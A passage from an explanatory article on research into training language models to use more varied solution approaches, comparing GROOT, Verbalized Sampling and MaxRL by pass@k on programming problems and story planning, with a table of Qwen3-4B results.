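GROOT and Verbalized Sampling also produced more correct examples. To check whether this explained the results, Gurung and colleagues trained other versions only on wrong solutions. These still reached 12.8 and 14.8 on the rarely solved problems at pass@64, while a model trained on correct solutions from 64 ordinary attempts per problem at a higher temperature reached 7.9. The variety of approaches therefore mattered more than the number of correct examples.

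Planning the approaches increased the compute for sampling each problem by a factor of about 1.25. The benefit extended to fiction, where models planned the next part of a story. After training with Verbalized Sampling, they produced at least one high-quality plan among 32 for 4.1% of sections, compared with 2.1% after training on ordinary samples. Quality meant how much a plan helped a model predict the author's actual text.

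### Rewards for rare successes

Reinforcement learning can also give more weight to problems that a model rarely solves, which should improve pass@k. Gurung and colleagues used one such method, MaxRL, for further training on programming. MaxRL divides each reward by the average reward for the group of attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that success is worth 8, and if four succeed, each is worth 2.

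MaxRL does not distinguish between approaches to the same problem, so a rare correct method receives no more reward than a common one in the same group. When Lee and colleagues rewarded variety directly, the models varied their wording or equations but used fewer approaches. *PRISM* (2026) instead trains a model to respond to a sampling control, and reports that this preserves variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

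The original Nemotron model improved in both breadth and accuracy after training with MaxRL. On the full sets of the two benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 13.2 to 22.6 and pass@64 from 30.4 to 46.3. Ordinary RLVR had lowered pass@k at large k in several earlier experiments, but Gurung and colleagues did not run GRPO on the same programming problems, so the new reward may not explain the gains.

The results for Qwen3-4B depended on its earlier training. The table gives scores on the rarely solved problems before and after reinforcement learning.

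| Earlier training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 → 0.8 | 5.2 → 11.4 |
| Ordinary samples | 0.2 → 0.7 | 5.2 → 10.9 |
| GROOT | 1.4 → 2.0 | 15.5 → 18.0 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 1.8 → 1.7 | 17.5 → 16.0 |

The model trained with Verbalized Sampling lost some of its breadth and gained no accuracy, even though MaxRL should favour pass@k. By the end, it still did much better than the model trained on ordinary samples.

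That advantage disappeared in Nemotron. After reinforcement learning, its pass@64 on rarely solved problems was 33.6 with Verbalized Sampling, 33.3 with ordinary samples and 31.0 with GROOT. Training on varied approaches helped this model improve sooner but did not give it more breadth in the end.
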